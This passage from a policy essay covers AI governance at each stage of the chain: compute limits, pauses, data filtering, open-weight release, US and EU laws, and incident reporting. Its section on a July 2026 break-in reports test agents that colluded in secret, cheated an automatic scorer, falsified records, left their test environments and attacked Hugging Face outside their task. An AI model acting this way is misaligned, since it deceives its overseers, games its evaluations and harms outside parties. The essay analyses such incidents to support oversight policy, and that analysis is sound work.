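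A hoard of AI chips loses its importance much faster than a hoard of plutonium, which stays usable for thousands of years. Sales of AI compute grow about 2.5-fold a year, so a hoard equal to 10% of this year's sales will equal 4% of next year's and less than 2% of sales the year after. A regime that cut off new chips would therefore weaken a cheat quickly, even if inspectors never found the old ones.

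The main objection is that most uses of chips are harmless. Uranium enriched to 90% is rarely needed except for weapons and a few special reactors, so a secret stock of it is cause for alarm. A warehouse of 50,000 AI chips is much weaker evidence of danger, because the chips might serve a hospital group, a film studio or an online shop. Critics reviewed by Hatz make this point, and add that private companies lead AI research and that its activity is hard to detect. A nuclear inspector can measure how enriched a sample is, but an AI inspector would have to find out what the chips were computing, which their owners regard as a trade or military secret.

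Regulating only the largest clusters would address part of the objection. It would not affect most users, since a hospital or a university can do most of its work with far fewer chips than a leading developer needs. The November rule also exempts systems that recommend products and videos. But the largest clusters also run chatbots and search engines for hundreds of millions of people, and an operator could claim to be doing that while training a new model. Controlling these clusters looks possible, but it would require far more intrusive inspection than weighing uranium does.

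A harder problem is that a trained model, unlike the plutonium in a bomb, is not used up and can be copied without any more training compute. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. A regime that stopped 95% of forbidden training runs could still fail if somebody published or stole a model from one of the rest.

The politics may be even harder. One work in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The Soviet Union had seen the earlier American plan as a way to preserve American dominance. China has similar grounds for suspicion, because the United States openly says its chip rules are meant to keep America ahead. The "Chips for Peace" proposal would provide the compensation that AI policy lacks by offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that accept the limits. Emery‑Xu and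 colleagues reconsider the 1946 idea of having a single international body do all frontier work. This would need less intrusive monitoring, but countries would have to give up some sovereignty.

### Training thresholds and pauses

Some campaigners want to stop the largest training runs, at least for a time. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, say this would require governments to agree on a threshold, prevent runs above it and check for cheating. They prefer to define the threshold by compute because officials can estimate it before a run begins, whereas tests of a model's abilities come later and may miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

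Some enforcement could be built into the chips. A chip might stop after a set number of operations until its owner obtained a new licence code. Or manufacturers might sell chips in fixed groups that exchange data quickly among themselves but slowly with other groups, so nobody could combine thousands of them for one training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of these devices are not ready. Chips already sold would lack them, though this would matter less and less as those chips aged.

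Better training methods also make any fixed compute threshold less effective over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every eight months. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 4.4 × 10²³ in three years (10²⁵ ÷ 2⁴·⁵) and fall below the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let regulators lower the threshold whenever someone reaches the same test results with less compute. But each reduction brings more users under the rule, which strengthens the harmless-use objection.

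The first training runs after a pause could also be much larger than the last ones before it. If chip factories kept expanding at the present rate during an 18-month pause, companies would be buying four times as much compute by the end of it. A lasting pause would therefore need limits on chip production as well as on training.

So far no government has imposed such a halt, and companies have retreated from promising one. In a 2023 policy, Anthropic, a leading American developer, said it would pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In terms of the displacement test for gain-of-function research (m × r < 1), Anthropic expects most of the work to move (a high m) to more dangerous developers (r above 1).

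That may be correct for one company acting alone, but every other company could say the same. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that organisers of a statement calling Anthropic unsafe gave the decision as one of their reasons. A promise to pause if rivals also paused would have met Anthropic's concern, provided that each company could check on the others. Biologists agreed to a joint halt in 1974, but they gave up some experiments for seven months, whereas an AI company that paused might lose its customers and investors.

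A joint limit would have to include at least the United States and China. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account, reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), said that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this. The two countries had set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September. None of these steps limits chips or training. The United States issued its rule on rented compute on the day Trump left for Asia.

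### Filtering the training data

A developer can also, without anyone else's agreement, leave dangerous knowledge out of the text a model learns from. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this for knowledge about biological weapons. It trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Some were trained on all of the text and others on a filtered version. The filter searched documents for terms common in dangerous biology, then passed any that contained them to a small model that judged whether to remove them. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

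Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore that knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), but the filtering remained substantially effective. Safeguards added after ordinary training usually fail within a few dozen steps of such an attack, and filtering outperformed the best of them by a factor of more than ten.

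Filtering dangerous information out of training data matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. A model that has only learned to refuse still contains the information, so a little extra training can bring it out. But the filtered models that were tested could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. They were also small, and a larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. The tests measured knowledge related to biological weapons, which is only part of what making one would take.

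Later work has tried to make removal depend less on sorting every document correctly. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues trained a small model to store what it learned from labelled biology text in one set of parameters, which they then erased. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of removing knowledge from an already trained model. Studies in 2026 found that screening training data can miss harmful material.

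Like the halt of 1974, filtering also depends on a specific warning about what is dangerous. Developers can list the facts that would help somebody grow a pathogen. They would struggle to make such a list for hacking, which uses much of the knowledge that honest programmers need, or for deception, which appears in most novels. Because data is easy to copy, a filter restricts only the developers who choose to use it.

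### Alignment research before training

Alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, is upstream when it changes how people train a model. For example, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* on differing amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents in which AI systems behaved well reduced the models' rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

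Denying people inputs such as chips and data reduces the number who can build a dangerous AI system, while alignment research aims to make the system less dangerous whoever builds it. Chip controls become less effective when buyers find another supplier. A published training method does more good as more developers use it, and nobody has to enforce its use if it also makes products more reliable. A single funder can pay for the research without a treaty.

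But a training method makes only the models trained with it safer. In the wheat example, resistant seed worked against a fungus from any laboratory, whereas a good training method can't stop a rival who ignores it or a criminal who wants a harmful model. Such a method can also speed up AI development, since a more obedient model is easier to sell. And researchers can't yet prove that a method effective on today's models will work on much more capable ones.

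The two kinds of control can support each other, because limits on compute may give researchers time to find better methods. Hatz describes a related argument by Ord, based on how poorly the secrets of the first atomic bombs were kept. If AI secrets leak as easily, rival teams will stay close behind the leader, who will have little time for safety work at the end. Alignment research therefore has to start well before the models that need it are built.

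### What open-weight release makes permanent

A company that offers a model through its own website can change it, restrict it or switch it off, but it loses that control over copies once it publishes the model's parameters. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on one sharing site that people had derived from Qwen, a family of open-weight models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Even if the site deleted them all, copies on private computers would still work. CFC-11 eventually leaves the air, whereas a model file can last as long as people keep copying it.

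Export law no longer covers this step. An American rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the parameters of some advanced closed models, but officials never enforced it, and the rule of November 2026 formally removed it. The United States now controls the chips used to train models far more tightly than the models themselves.

Open-weight models have benefits. Outside researchers can examine them directly, hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to another company, and Chinese developers' low prices make capable AI available to people who could not otherwise afford it. For most models so far, these benefits have probably outweighed the harm. Dangerous abilities change that balance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

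According to the same collection, open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. So when a leading company finds that its new model can break into computers and restricts access to it, defenders have about half a year to fix vulnerable software before anyone can download a similar model.

Publishing a model's parameters is, by Collingridge's standard, the least correctable decision a developer can make about it, because the developer cannot take them back. Waiting a few months to test the model first only delays users' access, while publishing too soon may do much more harm.

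## Controlling AI at release, in use and after incidents

Most of the harm from AI so far has come from how people used it. Fraudsters clone voices, and bullies make fake nude pictures of people they know. Limits on chips and training data do little to prevent this, because the same models also translate letters and restore old photographs. Anyone who wants to reduce these harms has to act when a company releases a model, when people use it, or after something goes wrong.

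### The case for acting downstream

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but hospitals, courts, firms and regulators must adapt before those abilities change much. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients.

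These bottlenecks offer ways to act that don't involve chips. A drug regulator can decide what evidence to accept from a computer simulation, and revise that decision when the evidence improves. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform themselves in this way. They criticise people who would protect every existing arrangement from AI, citing resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. They also criticise those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They say some of the AI industry's fiercest opponents share that expectation and so concentrate on slowing the technology down.

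Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, defences that depend on keeping models from people will eventually fail, and society needs defences that work no matter who has the model. They therefore favour many kinds of protection, including alignment, and call resilience the most neglected. A hospital that can run on paper for a week, for example, is safer from an attack made with any model.

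The argument is convincing about what delays AI's benefits, but less reassuring about harm. Hospitals adopt new tools slowly because they have ethics committees, insurers and patients who can sue. A ransomware gang that attacks hospitals has none of these and can use a new model the day it is released. Slow institutions may therefore delay the good uses of AI more than the bad ones. This makes resilience more urgent and leaves people less time to build it than the slow pace of ordinary adoption suggests.

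### Current laws, by the stage they act on

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's came first, and AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it a weaker successor to a bill the governor had vetoed the year before.

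California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards. A company chooses its own, and may loosen them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Its promises are therefore enforceable for as long as it keeps them in its framework. Under SB 53, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause training by explaining why.

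New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The first version, passed in 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with duties much like California's. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) adds to these duties by barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a register more than a licence, since the developer must give information and pay a share of the costs but need not prove that its model is safe.

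New York's attorney general announced a special AI unit in November to enforce the RAISE Act, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. But the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's full duties.

Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits, which begin in 2028, address a weakness of the other two laws, under which a company mostly reports on itself. However, an auditor can test a company only against the commitments it has made.

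The European Union also regulates particular uses. On 2 December 2026 it began to apply a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Officials can enforce such a ban without measuring a model's abilities, because the app's advertising makes its purpose plain. The ban has little effect on other users, who can still use the same image model to restore photographs.

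The EU has been slower with uses that are risky but worth having, such as software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. Its AI Act classes these systems as high-risk and requires their suppliers to manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These requirements were due to start in August 2026 for most such uses, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they have been postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

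| Stage | Main rules | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Production, including a developer's own use of its models | Regular summaries of risk assessments for internal use (California, New York) | January 2026; January 2027 |
| | Disclosure statement before developing or operating a model (New York) | January 2027 |
| Release | Published frameworks, and a report with each new model (California, New York) | January 2026; January 2027 |
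| | Independent audits of large developers, which may also cover other stages (Illinois) | 2028 |
| Use | Ban on nudification apps (EU) | December 2026 |
| | Duties for high-risk systems (EU) | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Response | Incident reports within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | January 2026; January 2027 |

The American laws in the table mostly require companies to disclose information, and only the European ones restrict what anyone may do with AI. Ordinary law fills some of the gap, because fraud committed with a chatbot is still a crime. The European postponement creates the problem Collingridge described, because it gives employers sixteen more months to build their hiring around software that nobody has yet had to check, and changing it will be harder by then.

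### Safety of the model and safety in use

A rule on a general model and a rule on its use depend on different kinds of evidence. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), by safety engineers at the University of York, compares the two. It uses "upstream safety" for what a general model can do, whatever anyone uses it for, and "downstream safety" for the safety of a product in the place where it works. The names "model safety" and "safety in use" avoid confusion with the stages of the chain.

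Engineers who work on safety in use start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose. They work backwards to all its possible causes, such as a sticking valve or a software error, then design the pump so that no single failure can hurt a patient. The controls needed depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers must limit its strength. In a factory, the people most at risk are those who repair the robot, and the most important control may be a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before repairs begin.

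Developers of general models cannot work like this, because they do not know where their customers will use the model. Instead, they test whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and they hire experts to try to get past its safeguards. McDermid and colleagues note how far apart the two standards are. In traditional safety engineering, a dangerous failure may have to occur less than once in a million hours of operation. In published tests of general models, attempts to defeat the safeguards have succeeded in tens of per cent of cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. A one in ten chance of tricking a chatbot matters little if the result is a rude poem, but it could kill someone if the result is a changed prescription.

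Good results in general tests can also mislead people about a particular setting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The tool did well when its maker validated it but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to use a doctor's prescription of antibiotics as one sign of sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness. A test of the tool's general ability would probably not have revealed this, but someone who studied how a ward works might have asked when each piece of information becomes available.

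McDermid and colleagues propose connecting the two kinds of work. Developers would tell engineers the general ways in which their models fail, and engineers would ask how each failure could appear in a given product. For example, models do worse on data unlike their training data. For a self-driving car trained in France and sold in Germany, engineers would turn that general warning into specific questions they can answer, such as whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car recognises them from as far away.

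The York group also warns against using one AI model to guard another. Suppose each of two models misses 10% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. But if both learned from the same data and the second misses half of what the first misses, 5% get through.

Regulators could divide the work along the same line. A shipping authority knows what a bad route can do to a tanker but cannot examine a general model. A national AI regulator could examine the model and advise the shipping authority. It could also watch for failures that cross sectors, such as train, ferry and plane booking systems failing together because they rely on one model. This division seems sensible, but current American law does not provide much of the information it needs. The state laws require developers to provide information about catastrophes, but a hospital or a ferry company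 also needs to know about ordinary mistakes. The method is also less useful when people download a general model and use it for whatever they like, because there is no specific setting to study.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

Open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking by about half a year, which gives defenders some time to prepare. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, called this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argued that using it to prepare is more realistic than trying to stop the spread of such capabilities permanently. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such preparations into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For fraud with cloned voices, for instance, a government could punish impersonation, a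 bank could call customers back before moving large sums, and an insurer could repay the victims.

How much the delay is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a leading company's model finds a serious flaw in a common program, and the flaw becomes easy for anyone to exploit t months later, when open-weight models catch up. If defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every h months, the share still open to attack at that point is

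share exposed = 2^(−t/h)

With a delay of six months, the share is under 2% if h is one month, 25% if it is three months and 71% if it is a year. Large cloud companies may manage an h of one month, while small hospitals with old equipment may be closer to a year.

The exposed share depends only on the ratio of t to h. When h is three months, doubling the delay to a year would cut that share from 25% to about 6%, and so would halving the repair time to six weeks. Chip controls and cautious release can lengthen the delay, and spending on repairs lets defenders fix more during it. Neither helps much without the other, because defenders can fix little in a few days and a long delay does little good if nobody repairs anything.

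The formula assumes that defenders start work as soon as the ability exists. In practice they can start only when the developer tells them about it, so a company that keeps a dangerous ability secret for three months uses up half of a six-month delay. Some defences also take far longer to build than the gap between models. A software fix may take days, but new ventilation for a country's hospitals, which would slow an airborne epidemic, would take many years. Governments would have to pay for this kind of protection before knowing which model would make it necessary, but they have reason to do so when it also protects people against natural epidemics.

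### Harms that nobody can repair and models that nobody can recall

Resilience helps only people who survive, and Bostrom's point that nobody could learn from a disaster that ended humanity applies to AI too. Kapoor and colleagues can answer that they want several defences, not resilience alone. The objection leaves the case for resilience intact but shows that resilience cannot replace prevention. People who think developers might permanently lose control of AI will give the objection more weight than people who expect only fraud and hacking.

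Open-weight models are a more immediate problem for controls at release, because nobody can recall them once they are published. SB 53 covers developers that publish a model's parameters as well as those that sell access, but it places no duties on the thousands of people who copy and alter the model afterwards. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that a model that passed its safety tests can become dangerous later. Extra training can strip its safeguards for as little as $200, and other software can give it new abilities. The think tank's examples come from older models.

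Once a model is public, rules on its use work better than rules on its release. Europe's ban on nudification apps applies whether the seller built the app on a closed model or a downloadable one, and officials can find sellers because they have to advertise, take payments and appear in an app store. The ban does much less about a person who makes such pictures at home with a downloaded model and sells nothing. Use rules therefore work better against commercial harm than against a lone attacker, who is the main worry when one person could kill many.

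CFG's other objection is that a dangerous model exists before its release, when thieves could steal it or staff could let it out by accident. CFG wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build. In 2026, an incident at OpenAI showed that a model can also do harm before release by acting outside its developer's control.

### The break-in of July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and intended each to work alone. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, investigated what they did. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on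 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone, and some agents joined even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the break-in to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments.

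A law that applies only from release could not have prevented this incident, because the agents were working for OpenAI, not customers, and at least one of the models was internal. The useful controls would have come earlier, in how OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy research group IAPS, calls the episode a clear warning shot and recommends that governments regulate how companies use their own models.

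California already did so to some extent. By July, SB 53 had for half a year required large developers to explain in their frameworks how they managed the risks of internal use, including models that get round oversight. The break-in happened anyway, which suggests that acting at the right stage is not enough if the law only requires companies to describe their precautions. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the suit succeeds, other developers will have a financial reason to isolate their agents better, so a penalty after the harm could improve conduct long before the next release.

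The episode also gives some support to the case for late control. Companies can repair this kind of harm, and outsiders learned more about how large groups of agents behave than they were likely to learn from a laboratory exercise.

### What incident reports can teach

Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied near misses as well as crashes. AI could benefit in the same way, but the state laws define a reportable incident narrowly. The definitions adopted by the State of California and the New York State Senate cover four events:

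1. someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result;
2. a catastrophic risk comes true, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage;
3. a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is hurt;
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

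The break-in at Hugging Face does not seem to meet any of the first three conditions. It might meet the fourth, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined. But a lawyer could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not OpenAI, or that the risk of a catastrophe did not materially rise. A company could decide in good faith that it had no duty to report one of the best-known AI incidents so far, so a year with no reports under these laws would be weak evidence of safety.

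The reporting deadlines matter less than they seem to because they start only when the developer discovers an incident or, in New York, has good reason to believe one has occurred. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity six days after the attack ended and told the public within two days of noticing, sooner than either state requires. A shorter deadline would not have helped Hugging Face, though better monitoring might have.

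The public will also have limited information. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. There are so few large developers that an account detailed enough to help engineers would often identify the company, so the summaries may be vague. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then spot patterns across companies, but outside researchers still could not.

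METR wants companies to record all such misbehaviour and investigate the root causes of the worst cases, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers. Researchers could use such records to find which training methods or test conditions tend to come before misbehaviour. In July, for example, many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The records alone could not show how common misbehaviour is, because a developer that looks harder will find more of it. Comparing companies would require knowing how many agents each one ran and how closely it watched them.

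The July investigation also shows how much outsiders depend on a company's goodwill. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential material. They had so many long records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits it knew that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting decisions. A law giving investigators a right of entry, as air accident investigators have in many countries, would remove most of that pressure.

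Even a thorough investigation describes only the models that existed at the time. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Companies have disclosed other incidents since. But METR could reconstruct the attack largely because the agents had left tens of thousands of readable messages, and more capable agents may leave fewer.
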